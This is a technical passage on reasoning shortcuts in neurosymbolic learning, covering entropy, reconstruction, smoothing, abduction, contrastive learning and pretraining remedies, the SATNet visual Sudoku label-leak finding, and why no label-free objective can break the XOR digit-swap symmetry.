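For this reason, there is no theorem for entropy like those for reconstruction or multi-task training, which give a condition that each concept map either meets or fails. Whether entropy favours a given map depends on the frequencies of the true concepts and the weight of the entropy term. Marconato and colleagues classify it as a heuristic that may mildly reduce the number of shortcuts.

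Uneven digit frequencies also put the entropy term in conflict with the labels. Reading every digit correctly gives a term of 0.02 instead of 0, because 0, 2, 5 and 7 are rarer than the other digits. To reach 0, the network would have to misname about 15% of the digits. The incentive to do so is weak here, but it grows as the data become less balanced. MNIST-AddMul contains only the digits 0 to 3, so even a network that reads them all correctly has a term of at least 0.40, which it could lower by calling some 3s 7s. Many concepts in driving scenes are also rare, and a later section reports the effect of the entropy term there.

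Other methods minimise entropy instead. In 2022, Ahmed and colleagues proposed penalising the entropy of the prediction for each input, computed over the combinations that satisfy the rules. This pushes the network to commit to one valid answer per image. A network can satisfy both penalties by being certain about each image and using all digits across the batch. But a confident shortcut already has zero entropy on every image, so minimising entropy does nothing to correct it.

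### What each remedy did in training

Marconato and colleagues trained DPL, SL and LTN ten times each with every combination of reconstruction (R), the entropy term (H) and concept labels (C). The concept labels covered only the digits 4 and 9, which make up a quarter of the digit images. In theory these labels are enough on their own, since α(4) = 4 forces s = 0 and α(9) = 9 forces t = 0. The table gives average label F1 and concept F1 on the test set.

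| Remedy | DPL: label / concept F1 | SL: label / concept F1 | LTN: label / concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| R | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| H | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| C | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| R + H | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| R + C | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| H + C | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
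| R + H + C | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without remedies, all three methods learned almost no digits correctly. The confusion matrices, taken from the runs with the best label F1, show that DPL and LTN used only three digits. Only two of the 36 maps use so few, so training favours the most collapsed solutions. DPL's label F1 of 85.1 means that many of its runs didn't fully fit the sums.

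No remedy worked alone. For DPL, entropy raised label F1 from 85.1 to 98.1 but left concept F1 at 0.1. The tie between the identity and the exchange would lead one to expect a network that spreads its predictions and fits the sums but gets every digit wrong, though other shortcuts would give similar scores. Concept labels alone also left DPL's concept F1 at 0.1. The confusion matrix shows errors even on 4 and 9, so the network hadn't learned the labels it was given, and the argument from α(4) = 4 didn't apply.

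Together, entropy and concept labels raised DPL's concept F1 to 88.0 and LTN's to 98.6, probably because they solve different problems. Entropy pushes the network away from the three-digit solutions, where training otherwise gets stuck, and the labels distinguish the two readings that entropy can't separate. If so, labels for a single digit would be enough once entropy has ruled out every collapse, because the identity and the exchange disagree on all ten digits, but the experiment did not test this.

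Adding reconstruction to entropy and concept labels raised DPL from 88.0 to 96.2. Without reconstruction, DPL still failed on the digit 7 in the inspected run, although other runs found all ten digits. Like entropy, reconstruction penalises merging digits, so it supports entropy here. LTN gained nothing from reconstruction because entropy and concept labels had already brought it to 98.6.

SL's concept F1 peaked at 61.5, with reconstruction and concept labels, and adding entropy to these lowered it to 47.2. With concept labels alone, SL read 4 and 9 correctly and little else, which roughly matches its concept F1 of 21.5. Label F1 stayed above 99 with every remedy because SL computes the label with a small extra network on top of its concept scores, and this network can learn the sums whatever the digits are called.

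LTN's intermediate scores reflect the all-or-nothing pattern within each group. If a model reads one group correctly and the other by a shortcut, its concept F1 lies between about 33 and 50, depending on how many of the misread digits it labels as digits from the correct group. LTN with reconstruction and entropy averaged 38.1 (standard deviation 16.7), and the inspected run had learned the odd digits but not the even ones. With entropy alone, LTN reached 53.9 but no longer fitted all the sums, so it isn't one of the 36 maps.

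### The cost in label accuracy

Some remedies made the predicted sums worse. Reconstruction lowered LTN's label F1 from 98.1 to 76.3, and entropy lowered it to 81.9. Using both lowered DPL's from 85.1 to 75.4. The models didn't learn good concepts in these cases, and learning them wouldn't have required less accurate sums, since the correct concepts fit every sum and can reconstruct every image. The drops come from training, where several objectives act on the same weights and the network settles on a compromise. The interference isn't additive, since LTN's label F1 recovered to 97.9 when both terms were active.

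How the authors chose the weights also affects these numbers. They picked each remedy's weight by label F1 on a validation set and then by the remedy's own loss. This is realistic, because in practice nobody has concept labels for validation. But label F1 hardly distinguishes good from bad concepts here, so the procedure can select a weight that leaves the shortcut in place. For combinations, they kept each remedy's individual weight and tuned only the joint strength. For LTN, they set the weight of the concept labels to 0.01 in the runs with labels alone and with labels plus reconstruction, because larger values interfered with learning the sums. The 0.2 in both rows is therefore weak evidence about how concept labels perform at a normal weight.

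The appendix doesn't give the number of annotated images, so the study doesn't show how few labels would be enough. Adding one kind of training pair could make the labels unnecessary, if someone can collect it. A 0 followed by a 1 has the sum 1, but a model with errors s and t predicts s + 1 + t. The prediction is correct only if s + t = 0, and since neither error can be negative, both must be zero.

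### Smoothing the concepts

Smoothing limits how certain the network may be. In its usual form for classifiers, it replaces a training target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower value and gives the rest to the other classes. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, express the idea as a condition on the extractor. If f(z | x) is the probability of the concept combination z for input x, then for every input

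max f(z | x) / min f(z | x) ≤ η

where η is a constant. A small η forces the network to stay close to uniform, and a large one allows almost any prediction.

They measure the harm from shortcuts by the *shortcut risk* R, defined as the concept loss minus the label loss. The concept loss is the average of −ln f(g | x) for the true combination g, and the label loss is the one DPL minimises. The risk is large if a model predicts labels well while giving the true concepts very little probability. Without any restriction on the extractor, it can be infinite, as the section on two-bit parity explains. With smoothing, the expected risk satisfies

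E[R] ≤ ½ ln(C − D) + ½ ln C + ln η

C is the number of concept combinations, and D is the average number that contradict the label, so C − D is the average number that fit it. For MNIST-EvenOdd, C is 100. Seven pairs fit each of the sums 6 and 12, and nine fit the sum 10. Half of the training examples have the sum 10, so C − D is 8. The bound is about 3.34 + ln η.

Most of this bound comes from the limit on certainty. A smooth extractor gives every combination a probability of at least 1/(Cη), so the concept loss is at most ln C + ln η, which is 4.61 + ln η here, regardless of the rules. Accounting for the rules and the data lowers this bound by only 1.26. A second version of the theorem, for a finite training set, adds terms that shrink as the data grow, but its bound still includes ln η.

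The condition also permits a network that is always wrong. Suppose the network sees a 4 followed by a 6, gives (5,5) and (6,4) a probability of 0.45 each, and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other 98 pairs. Both favoured pairs sum to 10, so the correct sum gets a probability of 0.91, while the true pair gets about 0.001. The ratio between the largest and smallest probabilities is 441, so the network satisfies the smoothness condition for any η of at least 441. Its shortcut risk is 6.8, below the bound of 9.4. An exact 50/50 mixture would violate the condition because the ratio would be infinite, but a tiny probability on each of the other pairs makes it finite. Smoothing thus limits the penalty for being wrong but doesn't stop the network from preferring a wrong answer.

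Smoothing also conflicts with reconstruction. Perfect reconstruction requires each concept to come from only one true digit, but a smooth extractor gives every concept some probability for every digit. Suppose the ten digits are equally frequent, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. If the decoder receives a concept drawn from this distribution, its loss per digit is at least 0.50, compared with 0 when the correct digit has a probability of 1. Training with both terms must compromise between them, or the decoder gets the missing information from the style variables, which defeats the purpose of reconstruction. Smoothing conflicts in the same way with concept labels, whose loss is lowest at a probability of 1, and with penalties that minimise entropy for each image.

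Smoothing and batch entropy are compatible, but this does not help when the network's predictions are uncertain. A network that assigns each digit a 10% probability on every image satisfies both perfectly, and only the labels push it toward definite predictions.

### Pseudo-labels chosen by abduction

Abductive learning trains the extractor on concept labels that a reasoning program infers, instead of adding a term to the loss. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes the loop. The extractor first predicts the concepts, and the program checks whether they imply the known label. If they don't, the program lists all the combinations of concepts that would (abduction) and selects the one that agrees best with the extractor's prediction. The extractor then trains on this combination as if it were correct.

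Suppose the network reads a 4 followed by a 6 as (4,5). The sum should be 10, so nine pairs are possible, from (1,9) to (9,1). Two of them, (4,6) and (5,5), differ from the prediction in only one digit. If the program selects (5,5), the network learns to read both 4 and 6 as 5, which makes the same choice more likely the next time. This correction step is never triggered if a shortcut already fits the labels. For example, a network that has learned the even-odd exchange reads the pair as (9,1), which also sums to 10.

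Yang and colleagues analyse how the selection rule affects the shortcut risk. The simplest rule picks any fitting combination at random. They prove that the risk is then lower than for DPL and similar methods, by at least

(ln C / (C − 1)) · (C − D − 1)

For MNIST-EvenOdd this is 0.33. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the definition of the risk subtracts the training loss. The same network has the same concept loss under both methods, and abductive learning has the lower risk only because its training loss is higher, so the theorem doesn't show that abductive learning learns better concepts.

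On MNIST-EvenOdd, random selection would give the network no reason to prefer the correct digit. A 4 occurs with a 6 (sum 10) and with an 8 (sum 12). Random pairs that sum to 10 contain each digit from 1 to 9 equally often, and those that sum to 12 contain each digit from 3 to 9 equally often, so the digits 3 to 9 are tied as labels for a 4. The other nine digits end in similar ties. With all 100 pairs, the correct digit would win these ties, because each digit would occur with ten different partners.

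A better selection rule gives a stronger guarantee. If the rule picks any particular wrong combination with a probability of at most κ, then for a smooth extractor

E[R] ≤ η² (C − D − 1) κ

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the bound goes to zero with κ, but it also grows with the square of η. With the η of 441 from the example above, the bound on MNIST-EvenOdd is about 1.4 million times κ, so it is useful only if the selection is almost never wrong or the network is very uncertain. A rule that rarely selects the wrong concepts must already contain information about the right ones.

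The experiments support this interpretation. Yang and colleagues built six versions of digit addition with 30,000 training examples each. The average number of digit pairs that fit a label rises from 7.40 at level I to 8.80 at level VI. They compared four selection rules: random choice, the fewest changed digits, the current network's own confidence, and the confidence of a fixed pretrained network. The table gives the percentage of digits identified correctly, averaged over five runs.

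| Method | Level I | Level VI | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 22.9 | 2.8 | 31.7 |
| SL | 33.8 | 8.9 | 27.3 |
| LTN | 39.1 | 7.2 | 21.3 |
| Abduction, random choice | 82.2 | 31.6 | 54.0 |
| Abduction, fewest changed digits | 80.6 | 19.5 | 51.8 |
| Abduction, current network's confidence | 89.6 | 4.0 | 58.0 |
| Abduction, pretrained network's confidence | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 |

The pretrained network read only 38.24% of the MNIST test digits correctly, yet using it brought the final model to 98.6% at every level. A weak but independent source of concept knowledge can evidently separate the few pairs that fit each sum. Relying on the current network's confidence worked well on the easier levels but fell to 4.0% at level VI, as one would expect if early errors reinforce themselves. Only 33.2% of the sums were correct there, so the failure isn't purely a shortcut. The same applies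 to DPL, whose label accuracy averaged 69.7%. Results also vary widely between runs. Random choice at level I has a standard deviation of 32 points, which is too large to rank the rules that don't use pretraining.

Smoothing the pseudo-labels also helped abductive learning, mainly on the easier levels. Yang and colleagues did not test either method on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the missing pairs leave 36 exact solutions. On driving images, DPL identified 57.7% of the concepts correctly, random abduction 77.0%, and abduction with a pretrained network 85.1%. Label accuracy rose from 69.0% with DPL to 75.2% with random abduction, but only to 74.0% with the pretrained network.

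## Visual Sudoku: contrastive learning and pretrained networks

The remedies so far that need no concept labels add a term to the training objective, and the network has to learn the concepts while it fits the task labels. A network can also learn to group images before it is trained with any rules. The best-known test of this approach is visual Sudoku, in which a model must complete a Sudoku grid whose given digits are handwritten images.

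### A Sudoku solver that had seen the digit labels

In 2019, Po-Wei Wang, Priya Donti and colleagues introduced SATNet, a neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples. The layer solves a relaxed version of MAXSAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold. Its trainable weights are the clauses. For Sudoku there are 729 variables, one for each possible digit in each of the 81 cells. After training on 9,000 puzzles with about 36 given digits each, SATNet solved 98.3% of new puzzles when the digits were entered as symbols. When the digits were images read by a convolutional network, it solved 63.2%. The model had apparently learned the digits and the rules together, from solved puzzles alone.

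*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) found that SATNet's published code had accidentally supplied the digit labels. The loss compared all 81 output cells with the solved grid, including those given in the puzzle, which SATNet passes through unchanged. With symbolic input, the given cells add nothing to the loss because output and label are identical. With images, the values passed through are the network's digit predictions, so the loss compared each of these predictions with the true digit. This is concept supervision, with about 326,000 digit labels over the training set.

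Chang and colleagues masked the given cells in the loss and reran the experiment with ten random seeds. Accuracy on symbolic Sudoku stayed at 97.6%, but accuracy on visual Sudoku fell to 0.0% on both training and test puzzles, and the network never read digits better than chance. Even with the leaked labels, eight of the ten seeds failed completely. In the two successful runs, the network learned to read digits before the SATNet layer began to solve puzzles.

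The masked model did not learn a reasoning shortcut, since a shortcut fits the training labels and this model fitted none of them. If the rules were fixed, Sudoku would leave a shared digit reader no shortcuts. For example, if the network read every 4 as a 5, any training puzzle with a given 4 and a hidden 5 in the same row would end up with two 5s in that row, which breaks the rules. The same argument excludes every other misreading. It doesn't strictly apply to SATNet, which also had to learn the rules, but a training accuracy of zero suggests that the optimization never made progress.

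Chang and colleagues also built a much easier test, in which a network turns a digit image into ten variables and a SATNet layer learns a one-to-one mapping from these to ten output variables. When both parts had a learning rate of 0.001, nine of ten runs failed. Accuracy reached 99.1% after they lowered the image network's learning rate, changed its optimiser and replaced its output function. But this test can't detect whether the network gives digits the wrong labels, because the layer can learn to undo any of the 3,628,800 ways of shuffling ten digits. A perfect score only shows that the network can tell the digits apart. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) mentions work on such "joint reasoning shortcuts" in models with learned rules, which are discussed further in the section on shared benchmarks.

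### Clustering the digits first

Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, restored most of the lost performance without digit labels. They first sorted the images into nine clusters with InfoGAN, a generative network that learns to produce images from a code and to recover the code from the image. On handwritten digits, one part of the code comes to represent the digit's shape, and others its slant and thickness. A good run groups about 95% of the digits correctly. Topan and colleagues then trained a smaller network to predict each image's cluster and used it as the digit reader.

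The reader now separates the digits, but its cluster 3 may contain the 7s. There are 362,880 ways to match nine clusters to nine digits. The rules of Sudoku are the same under all of them, so the SATNet layer can learn to solve puzzles written in cluster numbers. Only the labels of the hidden cells contain the real names. For each cluster i and digit j, Topan and colleagues compute a score

P(i, j) = exp( −BCE(y_j, ŷ_i) )

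Here ŷ_i lists each cell's predicted probability of belonging to cluster i, y_j marks the cells labelled j, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy between the two lists. If the layer places cluster 3 in exactly the cells labelled 7, then P(3, 7) is 1. The Symbol Grounding Loss is one minus the average of the clusters' best scores, with a smooth function in place of the maximum.

During this stage they kept the digit reader frozen, so it could not collapse. The layer filled only 22.3% of cells correctly, about twice chance, but that was enough to determine which cluster was which digit. They then fixed the matching, returned to the ordinary loss and trained both parts together. The table compares the results for whole test puzzles.

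| Visual Sudoku | Digit labels in training | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet as published in 2019 | Leaked | 63.2 |
| Rerun by Chang and colleagues, ten seeds | Leaked | 11.9 |
| The same with masking | None | 0.0 |
| SATNet with code corrected by Topan and colleagues | Leaked | 66.5 |
| The same, trained without digit labels | None | 0.0 |
| Clustering and Symbol Grounding Loss | None | 64.8 |

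Topan and colleagues traced the failures across seeds in the second row to a small implementation error, so those failures are weak evidence about the method. The zeros without digit labels remained after the correction.

Most of the remaining errors probably come from misread digits. The final reader identified 98.9% of the given digits. If one misread digit always made a puzzle unsolvable, 67% of puzzles (0.989 to the power of 36.2) would be solvable. This isn't a strict limit, because Topan and colleagues found that SATNet can sometimes work around a wrong input.

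The method needs fairly accurate clusters. The matching failed below roughly 88% clustering accuracy, and four of ten InfoGAN runs ended below that threshold. The runs behind the main result had a clustering accuracy of 95.6% with little variation, so they evidently exclude such failures. The number of clusters must also equal the number of digits, and the images must divide most naturally by digit shape, as centred handwritten digits on a plain background do.

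### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning clusters digits without learning to draw them, which InfoGAN has to do. For each image in a batch, a program makes two altered copies, called views, for example by shifting the image slightly or rotating it a few degrees. The network is trained to give similar outputs for two views of the same image and different outputs for views of different images.

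The usual objective is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues proposed in 2018. For a view i whose partner is i′, the loss is

ℓ(i) = − log [ exp(s(i, i′)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where s measures the similarity of two outputs, τ is a constant called the temperature, and k runs over the partner and one view of each other image in the batch. The fraction is the probability of picking the partner out of the list, if more similar outputs are more likely to be picked.

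The loss must act on the concept layer to influence the concepts. Contrastive learning normally acts on a long feature vector inside the network, but a network can keep the digits apart in these features and still merge them in the last step, when it assigns one of ten names. On the concept layer, s can be the probability that the two views receive the same name when each name is sampled from the network's predicted distribution.

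In this example, the batch has one image each of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and τ = 0.2. The four candidates for each view are its partner and one view of each of the other three images. The second and third rows of the table show shortcuts that fit the two training sums from the section on sum and product, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5.

| Reading of 2, 3, 4, 5 | Average InfoNCE loss |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 (correct) | 0.02 |
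| 1, 4, 3, 6 (all renamed) | 0.02 |
| 4, 1, 5, 4 (2 and 5 merged) | 0.36 |
| The same digit for every image | 1.39 |
| A probability of 10% for each digit, on every image | 1.39 |

In the third row, views of the 2 and the 5 are indistinguishable. The loss is 0.70, close to a decoder's loss of log 2 when it must rebuild two different inputs from one concept. Of the 60 maps that fit the two sums, the contrastive term penalises all 24 that merge digits. It doesn't distinguish between the other 36, of which only one is correct. A decoder that rebuilds each digit separately also penalises the 24 and doesn't distinguish between the 36.

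The last row shows an advantage of InfoNCE over the entropy term from the previous section. The entropy term reaches its best value when the network assigns equal probability to every class on every image. InfoNCE gives that network as high a loss as a completely collapsed one, because the outputs for positive pairs are no more similar than those for negative pairs.

Marconato and colleagues describe contrastive learning as easier to implement than reconstruction and much easier to optimise. It needs no decoder, and the network doesn't have to account for every pixel. They state that it offers no formal guarantee of reducing the number of shortcuts. One reason is that the loss pushes different images apart even if they show the same concept. If the batch contains two different 3s, a 4 and a 5, the correct reading has an average loss of 0.36, but a network that calls one of the 3s an 8 gets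 0.02. With ten labels and a batch of 100 images, ten of each digit, the network has to reuse labels. The correct reading then has a loss of 2.36, and merging two digits raises it only to 2.49.

For large batches, this repulsion resembles the entropy term, because the contrastive loss is lowest when the network uses all names equally often. It therefore has the same weakness on unbalanced data. In MNIST-AddMul, for example, only the digits 0 to 3 occur, so the network can lower the contrastive loss by giving upright and slanted 1s different names, and only the loss on the labels penalizes this.

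On whole photographs, a network can also match the two views of a street scene by the buildings or the weather and ignore the traffic light, much as a decoder can use the style variables.

Marconato and colleagues expect contrastive learning to work about as well as reconstruction in practice, based on the argument about collapse. However, their survey lists no results for contrastive learning in any of its four groups of benchmarks, which cover digit arithmetic, two sets of images with geometric shapes, and driving scenes.

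### When an alteration changes the concept

The alterations determine which images the network must treat as the same. Rotating a 3 by ten degrees leaves it a 3, but rotating a 6 by 180 degrees produces a 9, and a network trained on such pairs learns to map 6s and 9s to the same symbol. The contrastive term then encourages the collapse it is supposed to prevent, and the label objective has to counteract it.

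Alterations that are harmless for recognising objects can interfere with learning the concepts that rules use. Changing an image's colours helps a network recognise a car of any colour, but it removes the difference between a red and a green light. Mirroring a street scene turns a free left lane into a free right lane. A random crop may cut out the only pedestrian, so that one view shows a reason to stop and the other doesn't. Someone who knows what the concepts mean must therefore choose the safe alterations, although this takes much less work than labelling images.

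### What a pretrained network adds

A concept extractor can start from a pretrained backbone, a network already trained on a large image collection. Some backbones, such as DINO, learn from images alone. If the backbone's features already place images of the same concept close together, a small output layer tends to give those images the same label. It is then hard to train the layer to read upright 4s correctly but slanted 4s as 5s, because it would have to split the cluster of 4s.

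Pretraining doesn't reduce the number of concept maps, because these already treat all images of a digit alike. An output layer can merge two clusters or swap their labels as easily as it can label them correctly. Pretraining mainly changes where the search starts. Topan and colleagues got more from it because they also froze the reader while learning the rules, which excluded every collapse. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) adds labelled examples as prototypes in the feature space and proves that fewer shortcuts remain if the concepts form clusters there. A later section covers this method.

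How well the clusters match the concepts depends on the task. Features of a whole street scene may group frames by time of day, and a pedestrian who fills 1% of the image may barely affect those features.

Yang and colleagues prove a bound for pretrained extractors, with the same shortcut risk R as in their result on smoothing. They assume that, for every input x, the network gives each wrong concept combination z a probability of at most ε:

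f(z | x) ≤ ε, for every z other than the true combination

Under this assumption, the expected risk satisfies

E[R] ≤ ½ ln(C − D) + (C − 1)ε² / (2(C − 1)ε² − 4(C − 1)ε + 2)

C is again the number of combinations, and C − D is the average number that fit the label. For MNIST-EvenOdd, C is 100 and C − D is 8, and the bound is 1.04 when ε = 0.001. Nearly all of this comes from the first term, which does not depend on pretraining.

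The assumption itself implies a bound ten times tighter than the theorem's. If each of the 99 wrong pairs has a probability of at most 0.001, the correct pair has at least 0.901. The concept loss is then at most 0.10, and the shortcut risk can't exceed the concept loss. The theorem also stops working at an ε of about 0.005, where the denominator reaches zero, although the network must still give the correct pair a probability of about one half.

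For abductive learning, the same assumption tightens the bound considerably. With smoothing, the bound was about 1.4 million times κ, the largest probability of selecting any particular wrong combination. With pretraining at ε = 0.001, it falls to 0.008κ. But a network this accurate already identifies the concepts correctly on every image, so the bound adds little.

Yang and colleagues intend the assumption for networks pretrained on annotated data. Self-supervised pretraining does not meet it, because a network that clusters the digits perfectly but swaps two labels gives a wrong combination a probability near 1. Their experiments are more informative than the theorem. The pretrained network that guided abductive learning well in the previous section misread most digits, so it did not come close to meeting the assumption for any useful ε.

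### Clusters without names

Topan and colleagues could recover the digits' names because Sudoku labels consist of digits. Many tasks have labels that contain no names. In two-bit parity, a network that flips every bit clusters the bits perfectly but names them wrongly. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses this network as its example of a shortcut. The next section explains why clustering cannot correct the names.

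Some authors therefore train without concept labels and then match the clusters to the true concepts using a few annotated examples. Marconato and colleagues warn that this works only if the network has learned the right concepts in shuffled order. If it has put the 6s and 9s into one cluster, renaming the clusters can't separate them, so the matching depends on preventing such collapse during training.

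## Parity of two digits: what no label-free objective can decide

Suppose one shared network classifies two images, each a handwritten 0 or 1, and the label is the parity (XOR) of the two digits. As with raw bits, the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1, and neither more data nor any of the label-free objectives described so far can remove it.

### A renamed network has the same loss

Let β be the rule that turns a combination of concepts into a label. Let π be a renaming, a one-to-one exchange of concept values that applies to every object in the same way. For XOR, π exchanges 0 and 1. Suppose the renaming never changes a label:

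β(π(c)) = β(c), for every combination c

Take any network p(c | x), good or bad, and build a renamed copy q that outputs π(c) with the probability that p gives to c. The copy's probability for a label y is

q(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all c with β(π(c)) = y

By assumption, the combinations with β(π(c)) = y are exactly those with β(c) = y, so the sum equals p(y | x). DPL's likelihood and the Semantic Loss both depend on this sum, so each is the same for both networks on every input. LTN also gives both networks the same loss if their outputs are certain. For uncertain outputs, this requires a formula that treats the two values alike, such as "a and not b, or b and not a".

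The label-free objectives don't separate the two networks either. The copy can have a decoder that undoes the renaming and then applies the original decoder, so it reconstructs every image equally well. The entropy term is a sum over the average frequencies of the names, and contrastive similarity, the probability that two views receive the same name, is also a sum over names. Renaming only reorders the summands. The same holds for the smoothing ratio and for penalties on the entropy of each prediction. If every term has the same value for both networks, so does every weighted combination of them.

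The table compares an example network with its renamed copy when all four digit pairs occur equally often. The network gives images of 0 a 90% probability of being a 0, and images of 1 an 80% probability of being a 1.

| Average loss | Network | Renamed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels (DPL) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Reconstruction of the digit from a sampled concept | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Entropy term | 0.01 | 0.01 |
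| InfoNCE, one 0 and one 1 per batch, τ = 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Concept loss per digit, which needs concept labels | 0.16 | 1.96 |

With an ordinary output layer and a common optimiser, the tie also means that digit accuracy averages 50% over many training runs. The layer has one row of weights for each name, and the program draws all rows from the same distribution. Exchanging the rows turns one starting network into another that is equally likely. The optimiser treats all rows alike, so if the two networks train on the same batches, they remain identical except that the names are swapped. Every run that learns the right digits therefore has an equally likely counterpart that learns the swap. A pretrained backbone doesn't change this if its output layer starts from random weights. Choosing the run with the best validation label accuracy doesn't help either, because its counterpart predicts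 the labels equally well.

Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues had already made the same point about label accuracy in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), for DPL and other neuro-symbolic architectures. They expected shortcuts wherever the training loss neither measures concept quality nor correlates with it. Reconstruction and entropy correlate with it on many tasks, but on XOR they add nothing, because the labels already rule out collapse.

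The model can't represent its uncertainty either. For a 0 followed by a 1, this would mean giving (0,1) and (1,0) a probability of one half each, but DPL can't do so because it treats the digits as independent. Van Krieken and colleagues analysed this limitation in 2025.

### Four ways to break the tie

The argument makes three assumptions. The renaming must preserve the output of every rule the model trains on, training must be able to reach the renamed network and decoder, and no term in the objective may refer to a particular name. A weaker version holds when the renaming preserves only the labels of the training combinations, as exchanging even and odd digits does on MNIST-EvenOdd. The objectives then still give the original and renamed networks the same value if the networks put all their probability on one answer, but may give them different values otherwise. Every method that breaks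 the tie violates one of the three assumptions.

Knowing how often each digit appears can help distinguish the correct reading from the swap if the frequencies are unequal. Suppose 70% of the training images show a 0. The entropy term can't use this imbalance, because it is 0.12 whether the network uses the name 0 for 70% of the images or for 30%. But if the true frequencies are known, a penalty on the gap between predicted and known frequencies (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is 0 for the correct reading and 0.34 for the swap. The penalty for the swap weakens as the two frequencies get closer. At 52% and 48% it is only 0.003, and in a batch of 64 images the share of 0s varies by about 6 percentage points from chance alone, which is enough to hide the 4-point gap. The known frequencies must also describe the training images, not some other population.

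Requiring the model to also predict the OR of the digits breaks the symmetry. A pair of 0s has OR label 0, but the swapped network classifies both digits as 1 and predicts 1. Only pairs of equal digits need the extra labels, because the OR of a 0 and a 1 is 1 with or without the swap. Adding a third image to the parity task also breaks the symmetry.

Restricting the decoder or network can rule out the swap only if the restriction treats the concept names differently. The decoder in the argument can learn to undo any renaming, but a fixed decoder that has to draw a ring for the concept 0 and a stroke for the concept 1 can't, so the reconstruction loss would penalise the swap. Making the network or decoder smaller doesn't help, because the renamed copy has the same size. Supplying the ring and the stroke amounts to providing one example image per concept.

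A single image of a 0, labelled as a 0, gives a high loss to a network that swaps the two digits. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino confirm that one label is enough. Their program found one shortcut for MNIST-XOR and removed it by fixing the value of one concept. That conclusion assumes that the network reads all images of a digit alike. In practice, a flexible network could memorise the labelled image and swap the rest.

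All four supply information about names that is missing from the XOR labels. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues concluded from their experiments that no general recipe for avoiding shortcuts was available. For tasks with such a symmetry, no recipe can work without outside information about the names.

### Zero label risk with unbounded concept risk

How wrong can the concepts be when the labels are perfect? Yang and colleagues answer this with the shortcut risk, the concept loss minus the label loss. They consider an extractor that can represent any function from inputs to concepts. C is again the number of concept combinations, and D is the average number that contradict the label. Their theorem states that if

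D < C − 1

then some extractor has a label loss of 0 while its concept loss grows without limit. D equals C − 1 only if every label in the data fits a single combination, so the condition covers almost every task of interest.

The proof relies on the fact that if a label fits two or more combinations, the extractor can put all its probability on a wrong one. The model then predicts the label with certainty, but the true combination has probability 0, so its negative logarithm, the concept loss, is infinite. In XOR, C is 4 and every label contradicts two pairs, so D is 2 and the theorem applies. A shared network that gives each digit's true value a probability of 0.01 has a label loss of 0.02 and a concept loss of 9.2 per pair. At 0.001, the label loss falls to 0.002 and the concept loss rises to 13.8.

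Yang and colleagues describe an extractor that gets the concepts wrong on every sample. The condition doesn't guarantee that such an extractor exists, because some labels may fit only one combination of concepts. It does guarantee an extractor that gets the concepts wrong on some inputs, and one input with an infinite concept loss makes the average infinite. In XOR, each label fits more than one combination, so an extractor can get the concepts wrong on every image.

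The theorem also doesn't cover networks with a restricted design. In addition with all 100 pairs, D is 93.3, well below the 99 that the theorem would require to rule out unbounded risk, but a shared network still has no shortcut. D can even rank tasks in the wrong order for such networks. Yang and colleagues use XOR and OR to illustrate that rules differ in how much they reveal. The label "false" determines both concepts under OR and neither under XOR. But when all four pairs are equally frequent, D is 2 for XOR and only 1.5 for OR, because the label "true" fits three pairs under OR. D therefore ranks XOR as the more informative rule. This is correct for a joint extractor, which has 16 optimal maps under XOR and 27 under OR, but wrong for a shared network, where OR leaves only the identity and XOR also leaves the swap.

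Marconato and colleagues suggest raising D by adding more specific constraints where possible. Training on XOR and OR together raises D to 2.5, which is below 3 because a joint extractor can still confuse (0,1) with (1,0). The two rules are enough for a shared network.

### Swaps and rotations

For XOR, it's enough to test whether exchanging two names preserves the labels. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino ask when this test is enough in general. They consider one-to-one maps from the classes the network distinguishes to the concept names, and call a map valid if it satisfies every constraint. The constraints have the *discrimination property* if exchanging two names in a valid map always makes it invalid.

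If a task has no shortcuts, only the intended map is valid, so exchanging two of its names must give an invalid map. In MNIST-Half, exchanging 2 and 3 is invalid because it turns the training sum 2 + 4 = 6 into 3 + 4 = 7.

The converse is false, as their example with three symbols shows. The intended names are 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require each symbol after the first to be the successor of the one before it, where the successor of 2 is 0. There are six one-to-one ways to name the symbols.

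| Names given to the three symbols | Change from the intended names | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | None | Yes |
| 1, 2, 0 | Rotation by one | Yes |
| 2, 0, 1 | Rotation by two | Yes |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0 and 1 exchanged | No |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0 and 2 exchanged | No |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 exchanged | No |

Swapping two names in any of the three valid maps gives one of the three invalid ones, so the task has the discrimination property. It still has two shortcuts, because rotating all the names together preserves which name follows which.

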